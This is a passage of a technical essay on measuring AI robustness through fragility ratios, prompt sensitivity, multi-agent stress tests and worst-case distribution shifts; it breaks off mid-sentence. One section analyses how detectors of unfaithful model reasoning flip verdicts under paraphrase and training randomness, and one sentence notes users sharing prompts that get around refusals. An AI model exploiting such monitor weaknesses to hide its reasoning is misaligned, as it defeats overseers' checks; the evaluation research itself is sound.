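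Taleb and Douady express the comparison as a ratio of the average to the middle result, here 1.56. A ratio of 1 means the three results show no bend. For rare AI failures, the difference is easier to use because the ratio is undefined if the model never fails at the middle setting.

### Fragility as the growth of the tail

The average of two stress levels mixes moderate and severe outcomes. Taleb and Douady define fragility using only the severe ones. Let X be an outcome for which lower is worse, Ω a central value, and K a much lower value at which the damage becomes serious. They use two quantities:

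- s is the average of Ω − X, counting zero whenever X is above Ω.
- ξ is the average of Ω − X, counting zero whenever X is above K.

So s is the whole average shortfall and ξ is the part of it that comes from outcomes worse than K. Fragility at K is the rate at which ξ grows as a wider spread of outcomes increases s. In finite form, with steps of Δs,

V = [ξ(s + Δs) − ξ(s − Δs)] / 2Δs.

Suppose X has a normal distribution centred on Ω, and K is two standard deviations below Ω. Outcomes worse than K then contribute 14% of the average shortfall. If the spread increases slightly, they contribute 68% of the additional shortfall, so V is 0.68. A 10% increase in the standard deviation raises the average shortfall, s, by 10% and the tail's contribution, ξ, by 56%. A tester who makes a small error when estimating the spread from ordinary outcomes would therefore make a much larger percentage error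 about the tail.

Like first-order sensitivity, V is a slope, but of a tail quantity with respect to the spread of outcomes. Taleb and Douady use ξ instead of the probability of falling below K because a probability does not measure how bad the outcomes are. They also warn that the choice of K can reverse a comparison. One system can be more fragile than another when K is at the centre but much less fragile when K is four mean deviations below it.

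### From a concave response to harm in the tail

Computing V directly requires knowledge of the tail, which testers rarely have. Taleb and Douady argue that the shape of the response can reveal fragility without it. For an AI system, X might be the quality of an input and Y = φ(X) the quality of the answer. Their argument has five steps:

1. Below Ω, φ is smooth enough to have a second derivative, and better inputs always give better answers. The scale of Y is set so that φ(Ω) = Ω.
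2. A single parameter controls the distribution of X. Raising it increases the probability of falling below every level under Ω.
3. Under these conditions, Y is more fragile at φ(K) than X is at K if, and only if, a weighted sum of φ's curvature over all levels below Ω is negative.
4. If K is far enough into the tail, the weights are positive there and negative close to Ω. A response that is concave in the tail and straight from there to the centre therefore makes Y more fragile than X. For a normal distribution, K must be at least 1.585 standard deviations below the centre.
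5. Comparing the outcome at two stress levels with the outcome midway shows whether the response is concave.

The weighted sum and the signs of its weights are theorems, so whether the argument holds depends on its assumptions and the final test. An AI system can easily break the assumption that better inputs give better answers. For example, a model might refuse a badly garbled request but act wrongly on a slightly garbled one, so the worse input does less harm. Taleb and Douady also acknowledge that a tail can fatten and then shrink as the overall spread grows, so a measurement at one spread can give the wrong impression of another. They list conditions that typically prevent this, but a tester has to justify them for the system being tested.

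The weights affect where to test because they change sign. For a normal distribution with K two standard deviations below the centre, this happens about one standard deviation below the centre. Concavity nearer to the centre counts against the conclusion that Y is more fragile than X, because it adds proportionally more to Y's ordinary shortfall than to its tail. Taleb and Douady also give a version of the measure that compares the tail of Y with the spread of X. In that version, for a given slope at the centre, concavity anywhere below the centre increases fragility. Concavity found by a small test near normal conditions can therefore count for or against fragility, depending on the version.

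The most serious objection to the three-point test is that it gives information only about the range it spans. In the deficit example, the quadratic curve through the three points predicts a deficit of 175 billion at 7% unemployment, 100 billion more than at 8%, which is hard to believe even though 7% is only one percentage point outside the range. A response can also be straight across the tested range and drop sharply beyond it, or bend within the range and then level off, as with a bet where losses are limited to the stake. In the second case, concavity at moderate losses would exaggerate the danger of extreme ones.

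Taleb and Douady propose widening the range. A bank that has estimated its losses for a 15% fall in the stock market would repeat the calculation at 10% and 20%, then at 25% and 30%. If the ratio stays at or above 1 as the range grows, they regard the finding as broad. This answers the objection only up to the largest fall tested.

Taleb's 2013 letter to *Nature*, *‘Antifragility’ as a mathematical idea*, makes the stronger claim that measuring an item's fragility doesn't require its history or statistics, only whether it is "accelerating towards harm or benefit". This is right about the direction of the average effect if the response bends the same way across the range of conditions and the average condition stays the same. But the deficit example shows that the size of the effect depends on the statistics.

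Taleb and Douady give a separate argument for expecting harm to accelerate as shocks get stronger. The earth has close to 8,000 micro-earthquakes a day. If damage grew only in proportion to a shock's strength, the accumulated effect of these small shocks would already have broken a house or a coffee cup. They conclude that anything that has survived must suffer disproportionately more from large shocks. This reasoning depends on damage accumulating, as cracks do in a cup. A chatbot with fixed weights and no memory starts each conversation afresh, so its survival through millions of ordinary prompts is weak evidence about how harm grows with stress.

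In 2012, Taleb and Douady wrote that their three-point test "outperforms stress testing", and mentioned Dexia, a bank that fell into financial distress a few days after passing a stress test. In the abstract of their 2014 version, they claimed only that it "improves on" stress testing. They support their claims with theorems and worked examples. The Dexia case shows that a conventional stress test can fail, but not that the three-point test would have given a warning.

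### Prompts have no opposite direction

A tester can move unemployment a point up or down from 9%, but can't adjust a prompt this way. The smallest change to a language model's text input is one token, which is a word or part of a word. And if a tester replaces "list" with "name", no third prompt lies the same distance away in the opposite direction, so m(z − h) can't be measured. Embeddings give prompts continuous coordinates, but most points between two embeddings correspond to no text that a user could type.

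Prompt tests therefore usually report how much the results vary across several versions of the same request. An early example is *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* by Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), which covers formatting changes that should not affect the answer. *POSIX* (Renduchintala, 2024) describes another early approach, which used the variation ratio, the share of answers that differ from the most common one. If seven of ten versions of a question produce the answer "Paris", the ratio is 0.3. The ratio measures consistency rather than accuracy, so it is zero if all ten versions produce the same wrong answer.

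Variation across prompts is not divided by a distance, so it is neither a slope nor a curvature. Trying more versions of a prompt can widen the gap between the best and worst results but never narrow it, so a gap found with ten formats is not comparable with one found with a hundred. Renduchintala argues that evaluations should still include this variation, because users would generally prefer the steadier of two models with similar benchmark scores, and announcements of new models often leave it out.

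A local expansion would let a tester predict the effect of rewording a prompt without running the new version. *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (2025) defines a task of this kind, which is to predict how effective a prompt and each of its slight variations will be. The paper reports that language models can write such variations but cannot tell which will work best.

*Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) argues that much of models' apparent sensitivity to prompts comes from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly under each of two prompt formats. Under the first, it replies with a single letter, and the scoring program recognises all 80 correct answers. Under the second, it replies in full sentences, and the program recognises only 50 of them. Measured accuracy falls by 30 percentage points, even though the model answered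 just as many questions correctly.

A tester can find out how much of a gap comes from scoring by rescoring the original answers with a method that accepts different wordings. Any gap that remains is more likely to reflect a change in the answers' content. The part that disappears can still matter if another program has to read the model's output, because an answer in the wrong form is then a failure even when a person would accept it. The behaviour measure should therefore reflect who or what will use the answer.

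### Setting the stress in a multi-agent system

A tester can make finite changes to text more like changes in unemployment by defining a numerical stress level and writing prompts to match it. *When Stress Becomes Signal* (de la Chica, Vera and Rodíguez, 2026) does this for systems in which several language-model agents work together, using a method called CAFE. The method uses four kinds of stress, each with an intensity between 0 and 1: contradictory evidence, excess information, ambiguous references and outdated information.

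The study used 50 prompts asking for an assessment of a bank's risks, and ten stressed versions of each. Five systems answered all 550 prompts. The baseline was a single agent. The others were a team of specialists, a debate between an optimist and a pessimist, a debate with a controller that could ask for revisions, and an ensemble of three analysts whose answers another agent combined. An automatic judge scored each answer for coherence, well-grounded new inferences, handling of contradictions and preservation of structure.

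| System | Average quality, unstressed | Average quality, stressed | Relative drop | Jensen gap | Typical fitting error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 0.83 | 0.57 | 31.8% | 0.079 | 0.104 |
| Specialists | 0.81 | 0.55 | 32.8% | 0.087 | 0.116 |
| Debate | 0.83 | 0.55 | 33.7% | 0.078 | 0.113 |
| Debate with controller | 0.82 | 0.55 | 32.6% | 0.081 | 0.115 |
| Ensemble | 0.84 | 0.54 | 35.4% | 0.098 | 0.129 |

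Every system lost about a third of its measured quality, and no multi-agent design lost less than the single agent. Part of the drop may come from the scoring rules, because the judge deducted points for ignoring contradictions, overload and out-of-date information, which the researchers had added to the stressed prompts. The comparison also uses only two averages, one unstressed and one stressed, so it cannot show curvature.

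CAFE includes a step that resembles a local expansion. For each system, de la Chica and colleagues fitted a polynomial that predicts the judge's scores from the four stress intensities. Its linear terms estimate sensitivity to each stress, its squared terms estimate curvature, and its product terms estimate how stresses combine. The polynomial is fitted to results across the whole range of intensities, whereas a Taylor expansion is built around one point. On average it explained 45 to 49% of the variation in scores, but only 24 to 35% for the handling of contradictions, so its curvature estimates are probably rough.

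To calculate the Jensen gap in the table, de la Chica and colleagues used this polynomial to find the stress intensities that best matched the judge's scores for each answer, with a penalty for moving away from the real intensities. The gap is the spread of these inferred intensities minus the spread of the real ones. It was positive for all five systems, with 95% confidence intervals above zero. They interpret this as evidence that stress produces structured variation that a future system could learn from, and call it "antifragility-compatible".

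That interpretation has a weakness, because the gap comes entirely from variation that the polynomial did not explain. If the polynomial predicted every score exactly, the real intensities would match the scores perfectly and the gap would be zero. Some of the unexplained variation could be useful structure, but some could be randomness in the answers. The three systems with the largest gaps also had the largest fitting errors, in the same order, as one would expect if unexplained variation drove the result, but five systems are too few to settle the matter. A better check would run simulated scores with the same amount of noise through the whole procedure to measure the gap that noise alone produces.

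De la Chica and colleagues report that none of their systems improved under stress, and they warn against relying on the inferred intensities for individual prompts. Their study gives good evidence of a large average loss on one banking task with one judge. It does not measure antifragility in Taleb and Douady's sense, which would require beneficial curvature in the outcome itself. In *Position*, Jin and Lee (2025) use the word in yet another sense, for AI systems whose ability to handle rare events grows over time.

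### Checking a first-order assumption on text

Another way to get a numerical scale for text is to measure some feature of it, such as its length. Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues (2026), in *SIFT*, used this approach to study detectors that judge whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it actually reached its answer. A detector's verdict should stay the same after a paraphrase or another change that does not affect the truth of the matter. But its score may also depend on an irrelevant feature. If Δ is the change in that feature, their local-sensitivity assumption is

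change in score = γΔ + r(Δ),

where γ is the slope and r(Δ) becomes negligible compared with Δ as Δ approaches zero.

A verdict flips when the score crosses the detector's threshold. If the score starts at a distance t from the threshold, γ|Δ| must be greater than t and the change must go towards the threshold. Mohammad and colleagues assume that increases and decreases in the feature are equally likely and that Δ is independent of t. The change then goes the right way half the time, and the share of verdicts that flip is at least approximately

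½ Pr(t ≤ γ|Δ|).

For example, if the scores are normally distributed around the threshold and each change moves a score by half a standard deviation, the formula gives a flip rate of 19%. A detector can have this problem even if it ranks faithful reasoning above unfaithful reasoning almost perfectly, because correctly ranked scores can still lie close to the threshold.

They tested the assumptions on six kinds of change. In the table, the leftover effect is the size of r(Δ) relative to the linear term at the smallest changes. The imbalance is how unequal the increases and decreases were. The last column is the correlation between the size of the change and the distance from the threshold.

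| Change | Leftover effect (limit 0.10) | Imbalance (limit 0.05) | Correlation (limit 0.20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Reordered steps | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Format of a hint | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Language | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Reasoning budget | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Model family | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.17 |

Mohammad and colleagues conclude that local sensitivity holds for everything except a change of model family. They write that the balance between increases and decreases holds throughout, but by their own limit it also fails for a change of model family. The results for paraphrases and reordered steps make a linear approximation look reasonable for those changes. These results cannot confirm the assumption as stated, because it is about changes approaching zero and text does not allow arbitrarily small changes. Translating a passage, for example, is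 hardly a small change.

A good linear fit is also of little use if it relies on the wrong feature. With length as the feature, the formula predicted that 1.9% of verdicts would flip for a detector based on the stability of the model's attention patterns, but 28.2% did. For SIFT, Mohammad and colleagues' own detector, the predicted rate was 1.2% and the observed rate was 10.2%. The predicted and observed rates would have been equal if scores had depended on length alone and in exact proportion, so length explains very little of the instability. Mohammad and colleagues identify changes in the text's meaning as a more important cause.

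Some verdicts also change without any shift. To estimate how many, Mohammad and colleagues trained each detector four times with different random starting points and compared the verdicts. They write that this randomness accounts for over 80% of the instability across all detectors, but their figures support this only for the attention-based detector, where they attribute 23.2 of the 28.2 percentage points of instability to randomness in training and 5.0 to the shift. Without the repeated training, a tester would have overestimated the effect of the shift on this detector more than fivefold. For the other five detectors, randomness accounts for 27 to 30% of the instability. The exact figures deserve caution because the study is described as having eight models in some places and two in others.

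## Sensitivity to a change in the whole input distribution

A tester has to run the model again to find out how it handles a reworded prompt. But if a shift only changes how often familiar cases occur, the model's score on each case stays the same, so the tester can predict the new average from results already collected. The slope and curvature then describe how M(P), the average of the behaviour measure m, responds to a change in the distribution P. A distribution over thousands of inputs can change in thousands of directions, so the tester must either pick a few directions or search over all of them.

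### Shifts with a few parameters

Thams and colleagues break the joint distribution into steps, each giving the distribution of one variable when certain others are known. In their laboratory-testing example, the steps cover the patient's health, the doctor's decision to order a test, and the test result. A parametric shift changes one or more of these steps and leaves the rest unchanged.

The steps should follow the order of cause and effect if the shift is to represent something that could happen. Suppose age also affects whether a doctor orders a test. A tester could write down the distribution of test orders first, then the distribution of ages given those orders, and shift only the first. This is mathematically valid, but the shifted distribution would have a different mix of ages, even though a new testing policy can't change anyone's age.

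Let T be the variable that shifts and Z the variables it depends on. A shift of size δ multiplies the probability of each value t by e^(δt), then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. For a yes-or-no variable, this adds δ to the log-odds. With a separate δ for each value of Z, the method can represent any change in the probabilities of a yes-or-no variable, as long as none of them becomes 0 or 1. Continuous variables have to follow certain standard distributions, such as the normal distribution.

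Thams and colleagues prefer log-odds to percentages because the same change in percentage points can be ordinary for one event and very large for another. Raising a probability from 60% to 70% is a shift of 0.44 in log-odds, while adding the same ten points to a probability of 1 in 10,000 is a shift of 7.0. The chatbot's failing request type rose from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100, a shift of 9.2.

### Slope and curvature as covariances

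When δ increases slightly, the log-probability of each value t changes at a rate of t minus the average of T given Z. Values above the average become more common and values below it less common. The behaviour measure therefore rises if high scores tend to occur together with high values of T:

slope = E[cov(m, T | Z)].

Differentiating once more gives

curvature = E[cov(m, (T − E[T | Z])² | Z)].

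The slope and the second derivative are both averages under the reference distribution. With several parameters, the slopes form a vector, the shift gradient, and the second derivatives form a matrix, the shift Hessian. To estimate them, a tester fits one regression that predicts m from Z and another that predicts T from Z, then averages products of the residuals. The tester needs the model's scores and the values of T and Z, but not access to the model itself.

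In the laboratory-testing example, these covariances explain why a small rise in testing slightly lowers the model's average loss and a large one raises it. The table shows the average loss for each kind of patient.

| Patient | Loss if untested | Loss if tested | Effect of a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sick | 1.313 | 0.276 | −1.037 |
| Healthy | 0.313 | 1.082 | +0.769 |

A test order raises the model's predicted probability of sickness, which makes the prediction better for sick patients and worse for healthy ones. At the start, 73% of the sick and 27% of the healthy are tested, so the variance of the yes-or-no variable "tested" is 0.73 × 0.27, or about 0.197, in both groups. Half the patients are in each group, so a small rise in δ leads to equal numbers of additional tests among the sick and the healthy. The benefit to a sick patient (1.037) is larger than the harm to a healthy one (0.769),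 and the slope is ½ × 0.197 × (−1.037 + 0.769), or about −0.026.

As testing increases, fewer sick patients remain untested. At δ = 2, doctors test 95% of the sick and 73% of the healthy, and a further small rise adds more than four healthy patients for every sick one. The loss is lowest when doctors test about 56% of all patients. The curvature of 0.082 at the starting point already reflects this change in who gets the extra tests.

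A second parameter lets testing change by a different amount for sick patients. Thams and colleagues suggest showing the worst shift from this version to experts, who can judge whether it could occur. The model's original accuracy was 75%. With no limits on either parameter, worst-case accuracy was 16%, with only healthy patients tested, an implausible policy. Limiting the difference between the groups raised worst-case accuracy to 50%, but this was for a hospital that tests nobody. When the log-odds of testing had to change by the same amount for everyone and the testing rate could fall by at most 20 percentage points, worst-case accuracy was 69%.

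Finding the worst case within plausible limits can also help a developer choose between models. In a version of the example that includes age, a model that uses only age has the same loss under every testing policy. The full model, which also uses tests, has a higher loss than the age-only model if testing falls far enough. But for shifts of up to 1.5 in either direction, its worst loss was lower than the age-only model's loss.

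### How far the expansion holds

Thams and colleagues bound the error of the local expansion for a shift in one variable. With a single parameter, the error is at most ½δ² times the largest difference between the curvature at the starting point and the curvature at any point from there to δ. In the laboratory-testing example, the bound at δ = 0.5 is about 0.0014, and the actual error is 0.0002. At δ = 2, the bound is 0.19 and the actual error is 0.05.

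If the curvature never changes, the expansion is exact at any distance. This happens with squared-error loss when every relation in the data is linear and only the mean of a variable shifts. It also happens when a model's predictions are all wrong by the same amount. But in general, a tester can't work out the bound from the slope and curvature at the starting distribution, because the bound depends on the curvature at distributions the model has not yet been run on.

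Reweighting avoids the approximation. It multiplies each old score by the ratio of the new to the old probability of that case, then takes the average. If the tester knows the ratios, this gives the right answer on average for a shift of any size, but a few cases with enormous ratios can dominate the result. For example, a tester might use 1,000 old samples to estimate the new mean of a normally distributed input whose standard deviation is 1 and whose mean moves from 0 to 3. Formulas in the paper by Thams and colleagues give a standard error of about 17 for reweighting and 0.6 for the expansion. The expansion is also right on average here, because the quantity being estimated changes linearly with the shift.

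The ratios usually stay moderate for yes-or-no variables. When Thams and colleagues shifted the log-odds of ordering a test, the reweighting estimate stayed close to the true loss, while the estimate from the expansion moved away from it.

### The search for the worst shift

With many parameters, a tester may want to know which shift does the most harm. The expansion reduces this to maximising a quadratic function inside a ball whose radius is the greatest allowed length of the shift vector. Algorithms can solve this quickly even if the function curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others. Maximising the reweighted average directly is generally NP-hard.

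Thams and colleagues compared the two searches on the image classifier from the first section, which they had trained to predict gender. An image generator produced synthetic faces with chosen attributes, such as glasses, lipstick or baldness. The shifts changed the log-odds of eight attributes. Each attribute had a separate parameter for each combination of values of the variables it depended on, making 31 parameters in total. They set the radius to 2. If spread evenly, this would allow a shift of 0.36 in every parameter, enough to move a probability from 50% to 59%. Each search used 1,000 images, and they repeated the comparison 100 times. Because the faces were synthetic, they could generate new ones from each shifted distribution and measure the true accuracy.

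On average, accuracy fell from 0.912 to 0.874 under the shifts found by the expansion and to 0.889 under those found by reweighting. The expansion found the more harmful shift in 96% of the simulations and took 0.01 seconds on average, compared with 2.14 seconds for reweighting. In one typical shift, the share of older women who were bald rose from 4.7% to 10.9%, and the share of young women wearing lipstick fell from 92.4% to 86.8%. The classifier had apparently learned to treat baldness and lipstick as signs of gender.

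They then repeated the experiment with larger radii.

| Radius | True accuracy, expansion's shift | Expansion's prediction | True accuracy, reweighting's shift | Reweighting's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.874 | 0.863 | 0.889 | 0.821 |
| 4 | 0.812 | 0.798 | 0.830 | 0.670 |
| 6 | 0.736 | 0.711 | 0.746 | 0.463 |
| 8 | 0.681 | 0.601 | 0.670 | 0.264 |
| 10 | 0.648 | 0.466 | 0.596 | 0.130 |

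At radius 8, the expansion's shifts cut accuracy by 23 percentage points on average, compared with a predicted 31. From radius 8 on, reweighting found slightly more harmful shifts. Reweighting's predictions were far too pessimistic at every radius, because a search over noisy estimates tends to pick a shift whose harm is overestimated.

Combining the two methods predicted the damage best. When Thams and colleagues used the expansion to find a shift and reweighting to estimate its effect, the average error was between 1 and 2.3 percentage points at every radius. The expansion overestimated the loss in this experiment, but underestimated it in a separate simulation with nonlinear data.

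All of these shifts change how often combinations of attributes occur, but not what faces with a given combination look like. The method would miss a change of camera, for example, unless the data recorded which camera took each picture.

### The worst shift within a KL budget

A tester who can't name the variables that might shift can drop the parameters and limit only the size of the shift. Let η be a budget, the largest KL divergence from P that the new distribution Q may have. The aim is to find the highest average M(Q) within that budget. When η is small, the answer depends on just three properties of the scores in the reference data: their mean, their variance v and their third central moment k, which is the average cubed distance from the mean. The derivation has five steps:

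1. Give extra weight to inputs with high scores. Let Q_β(x) = P(x)e^(βm(x)) / E[e^(βm)], where β is above zero and the average is under P. Let ψ(β) = ln E[e^(βm)].
2. For any Q, KL(Q, P) = KL(Q, Q_β) + βM(Q) − ψ(β). Since KL(Q, P) is at most η and KL(Q, Q_β) is at least zero, M(Q) can't exceed [η + ψ(β)]/β. Q_β reaches this limit if its own divergence from P is exactly η, so the worst shift has the form in step 1.
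3. The average of m under Q_β is ψ′(β), and the divergence of Q_β from P is βψ′(β) − ψ(β).
4. For small β, ψ(β) ≈ M(P)β + ½vβ² + kβ³/6. The divergence is therefore about ½vβ² + ⅓kβ³, and setting it equal to η gives β ≈ √(2η/v) − 2kη/(3v²).
5. The average in step 3 is about M(P) + vβ + ½kβ². Substituting for β gives

worst M(Q) = M(P) + √(2ηv) + (η/3)(k/v) + terms of order η^(3/2).

Lam (2013) proves this expansion in *Robust Sensitivity Analysis for Stochastic Systems*. It requires that m is not constant and that E[e^(βm)] is finite for β near zero. Any bounded score meets the second condition. The variance sets the size of the square-root term, and the third moment adds to the harm if the scores have a long upper tail. For the best case within the same budget, the square-root term changes sign but the last term stays the same, so k/v acts like curvature.

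Suppose m is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and the model fails on 10% of reference inputs. Then v = 0.09 and k/v = 0.8.

| Budget η (nats) | Worst failure rate, first two terms | First three terms | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 11.3% | 11.4% | 11.4% |
| 0.01 | 14.2% | 14.5% | 14.5% |
| 0.1 | 23.4% | 26.1% | 25.7% |

The expansion works well here, but for failures much rarer than 10% it works only at much smaller budgets. The worst failure rate, as a function of η, has infinite slope at zero, and halving a small budget reduces the added harm by only about 29%. Lam concludes that the square root of KL divergence is the right scale for first-order effects. This is because, as with Fisher information, KL divergence grows with the square of a small change.

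On this scale, the worst shift can be compared with a parametric one. In the laboratory-testing example, the loss has a standard deviation of 0.49, so the worst shift raises the expected loss at a rate of 0.49 per unit of √(2η). A uniform cut in testing raises it at a rate of only 0.06, about one eighth as fast. Lam shows that no parametric slope can be higher than the unrestricted one on this scale. The gap between the two slopes measures how much less cautious a test becomes when the tester specifies a mechanism. However, the unrestricted worst case makes every kind of badly predicted patient more common, and perhaps no real hospital would change in that way.

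Lam's main result extends the expansion to outcomes that depend on several independent draws from the same distribution, such as the waiting time of the hundredth customer in a queue. For these outcomes, a tiny shift in each draw can have a noticeable effect. Suppose a chatbot fails on 1 query in 1,000. The chance of at least one failure in a session of 100 queries is 9.5%. With a budget of 0.0001 nats per query, the first-order estimate of the worst case is 13.6%, and the exact worst case is 13.8%.

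A KL budget allows only shifts that stay within the support of the reference distribution, as *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) notes. A tester who uses 1,000 test cases as the reference distribution can only reweight those cases. If none of them was a failure, the variance of the failure measure is zero, and so is the worst failure rate at every budget.

### Moving inputs instead of reweighting them

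A Wasserstein budget allows new inputs, because it limits how far probability can move. The distance in the first section was the average distance moved. The mathematics here is simplest with the root-mean-square distance, known as the Wasserstein distance of order 2. Let r be the budget, and suppose that a shift moves each input x by a small step s(x). If g(x) is the gradient of m at x, the average changes by about E[g(x)·s(x)]. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, this is at most

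r √E[‖g(x)‖²].

The worst shift moves each input along the gradient of m at that input, and moves it further where the gradient is larger. Bartl, Drapeau and colleagues (2020) prove in *Sensitivity analysis of Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization problems* that the root-mean-square gradient is the exact slope at r = 0, if m is smooth enough and its gradient does not grow too fast.

They also cover Wasserstein distances of other orders, which average the distance each input moves, raised to the power p. The slope is then (E[‖g(x)‖^q])^(1/q), with q = p/(p − 1). Suppose half the inputs have a gradient of length 1 and half have a gradient of length 3. The slope is 2.24 for p = 2. As p grows, the slope approaches the average length, 2, because no input can move much further than any other. This limit is the first-order sensitivity to a worst-case step, averaged over inputs. As p falls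 towards 1, the slope approaches 3, because most of the movement can go to the inputs with the longest gradients.

Bartl and colleagues propose this slope as a robustness metric for neural networks that does not depend on any particular attack. They also show that if a network already minimises its average loss on the reference data, retraining it for a small Wasserstein shift brings no first-order benefit, because even the best possible response has the same slope as leaving the network unchanged. If several networks tie for the minimum, the best response has the same slope as the least sensitive of them.

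The KL and Wasserstein slopes can be completely different for the same model, since one uses the scores and the other uses their gradients. If the reference data are a single input, a KL budget allows no shift at all, while the Wasserstein slope is the length of the gradient at that input. Suppose instead that a model fails on every fraud report and on nothing else, and that fraud reports lie at a distance D from all other messages. Small movements don't change the score, so the gradient and the Wasserstein slope are both zero. The KL slope is positive because a shift can make fraud reports more common. A Wasserstein shift can also do this by turning a share a of the other messages into fraud reports, but that takes a budget of D√a. A budget of r therefore raises the failure rate by (r/D)², which has no first-order term in r.

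Sauldubois (2026), in *Higher-Order Sensitivity Analysis of Wasserstein and Adapted Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Problems*, adds a second-order term. For an average and a distance of order 2, the expansion is

worst M(Q) ≈ M(P) + r √E[‖g‖²] + ½r² E[gᵀHg] / E[‖g‖²],

where H is the Hessian of m at each input. The last term averages the curvature along each gradient and gives more weight to inputs with steep gradients. If m(x) = x² and x has a standard normal distribution, the formula gives 1 + 2r + r², which is exactly the worst case.

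The theorem's conditions are restrictive. Sauldubois requires the gradient to stay away from zero, which rules out the fraud example. For an average, m must also bend downwards across the reference data. The example with x² shows that the formula can hold without these conditions, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it when m bends upwards, which is the more worrying case for a loss. If m bends upwards somewhere, the most harmful shift may move a few inputs a long way instead of moving all of them slightly. Its effect then depends on scores far from the reference inputs, which the gradients and Hessians at those inputs don't determine.

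### Shifts that nobody chose

A worst-case analysis assumes that a shift goes in the most harmful direction. Bansak, Paulson and Rothenhäusler (2023), in *Learning under random distributional shifts*, argue that this is too pessimistic for many social and economic changes, which arise from many small causes with no adversary behind them. The researchers treat the shift as random. In their basic model, the change in the probability of any event A has mean zero and variance κP(A)(1 − P(A)), where κ, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the shift.

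When this assumption applies to a whole input distribution, the change in M averages zero and has a standard deviation of √(κv). With a failure rate of 10% and κ = 0.001, the rate typically moves up or down by about 1 percentage point. The size of this change, like the KL slope, depends on the standard deviation of the scores, so both approaches rank behaviour measures by sensitivity in the same order.

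With n types of input, a small random shift of strength κ has an average KL divergence of about ½κ(n − 1). The worst shift with that divergence changes M √(n − 1) times as much as the random shift typically does, or about 32 times as much with 1,001 types of input. Similarly, random noise in a single input has less effect than the worst step of the same size, by a factor of about the square root of the number of dimensions.

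Bansak and colleagues use their model to compare ways of predicting how asylum seekers will fare in different places. A long-term outcome takes two periods to observe, so a forecast for new arrivals has to rely on people who arrived two periods ago, and the world may have shifted twice since then. The forecast's expected squared error is approximately the sum, over the shifts, of each shift's strength multiplied by the forecast's sensitivity to it. For the standard forecast, the sensitivity is the variance in outcomes that people's recorded characteristics don't explain. They reason that this variance comes from unrecorded factors, which may change between periods.

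This suggests a way to reduce the error without knowing which shift will occur. The hybrid method of Bansak and colleagues also uses a short-term outcome, such as how people are doing after one period, which is available for more recent arrivals. Suppose recorded characteristics leave a variance of 0.20 unexplained, adding the short-term outcome reduces this to 0.08, and the earlier and later shifts each have a strength of 0.01. The standard forecast has an expected squared error of about 0.01 × 0.20 + 0.01 × 0.20 = 0.0040. The hybrid is less sensitive to the earlier shift and equally sensitive to the later one, so its error is about 0.01 × 0.08 + 0.01 × 0.20 = 0.0028.

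On data about asylum seekers in the Netherlands and an early education programme in the United States, the hybrid had substantially lower squared error than the alternatives. This is stronger evidence for the method than for the assumption that the shifts were random in the way the model describes, because more recent data would also help if conditions had moved steadily in one direction. The model excludes such trends unless the recorded characteristics capture them. The model also doesn't suit a chatbot whose users share prompts that get around its refusals, because those users push the distribution towards inputs on which the chatbot fails.

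## Why local measures can miss rare, large changes

Suppose a tester measures a model's slope and curvature, finds that both are close to zero, and concludes that the model will be safe under a large shift. This conclusion depends on four premises:

- The response has no cliff. In other words, the behaviour measure doesn't jump somewhere between the starting point and the shifted conditions.
- The shift is small enough for the local expansion to be accurate.
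- The shift only changes how often familiar inputs occur, and brings no new kinds of input.
- The failures that matter appear in the data used to estimate the slope and curvature.

If any one of these is false, the conclusion can be badly wrong.

### A response with a cliff

Suppose a model's failure rate depends on a stress level s as follows:

f(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−20(s − 1))).

The failure rate stays close to 0 until s approaches 1, then climbs steeply towards 100%. At s = 0 the rate is 2.1 × 10⁻⁹, the slope is 4.1 × 10⁻⁸ and the curvature is 8.2 × 10⁻⁷. The local expansion from s = 0 predicts a failure rate of 4.6 × 10⁻⁷ at s = 1, or about one failure in 2.2 million, but the true rate there is 50%.

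Higher derivatives don't help much. With five derivatives the predicted rate at s = 1 is 0.007%, and with ten it is 1.1%. Nobody could estimate ten derivatives of a failure rate from noisy test results. Beyond about s = 1.01, even the full Taylor series diverges. This is because f has no finite value at the complex numbers 1 ± πi/20, and a Taylor series converges only up to the distance of the nearest such point, which is 1.012 here. At s = 1.1, where the true failure rate is 88%, adding more terms eventually makes the prediction worse.

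Some responses can't be predicted from their derivatives at the starting point, even if every derivative is known exactly. The function e^(−1/s²), set to 0 at s = 0, is smooth everywhere, and all its derivatives at s = 0 are zero. A response that is always zero has the same derivatives there, but this function reaches about 0.37 at s = 1.

Steep drops also occur in trained networks. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) plotted a classifier's lead (the gap between its top two scores) around one CIFAR-10 image. For a standard network, ResNet-56, the lead fell from 10.2 to 0 within a Euclidean distance of about 0.07. If pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1 and the change is spread evenly over the image, each pixel changes by about a third of one brightness level out of 255. The size of the lead did not show that such a steep drop was nearby. The gradient might have shown it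 if the lead was already falling steeply at the image itself. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' comparison of attacks is better evidence that slopes can miss such drops, because PGD fooled their original network far more often than a single step along the signs of the gradient did.

### A KL budget larger than the failure rate

The expansion can also become inaccurate without a cliff if the shift is too large. For a model that failed on 10% of reference inputs, the expansion of the worst failure rate within a KL budget was still fairly accurate at 0.1 nats. The table repeats the calculation for a model that fails on one input in a million, with rates given as failures per million inputs.

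| Budget η (nats) | First two terms | First three terms | Exact worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 0.0001 | 15 | 48 | 38 |
| 0.01 | 140 | 3,500 | 1,600 |
| 1 | 1,400 | 330,000 | 95,000 |

At 0.01 nats, the slope alone underestimates the worst case by a factor of 11, and including curvature overestimates it by a factor of 2.2. The expansion works only for budgets comparable with the failure rate p or smaller. To see why, let R be the factor by which failures grow. As long as failures remain rare, the worst case satisfies

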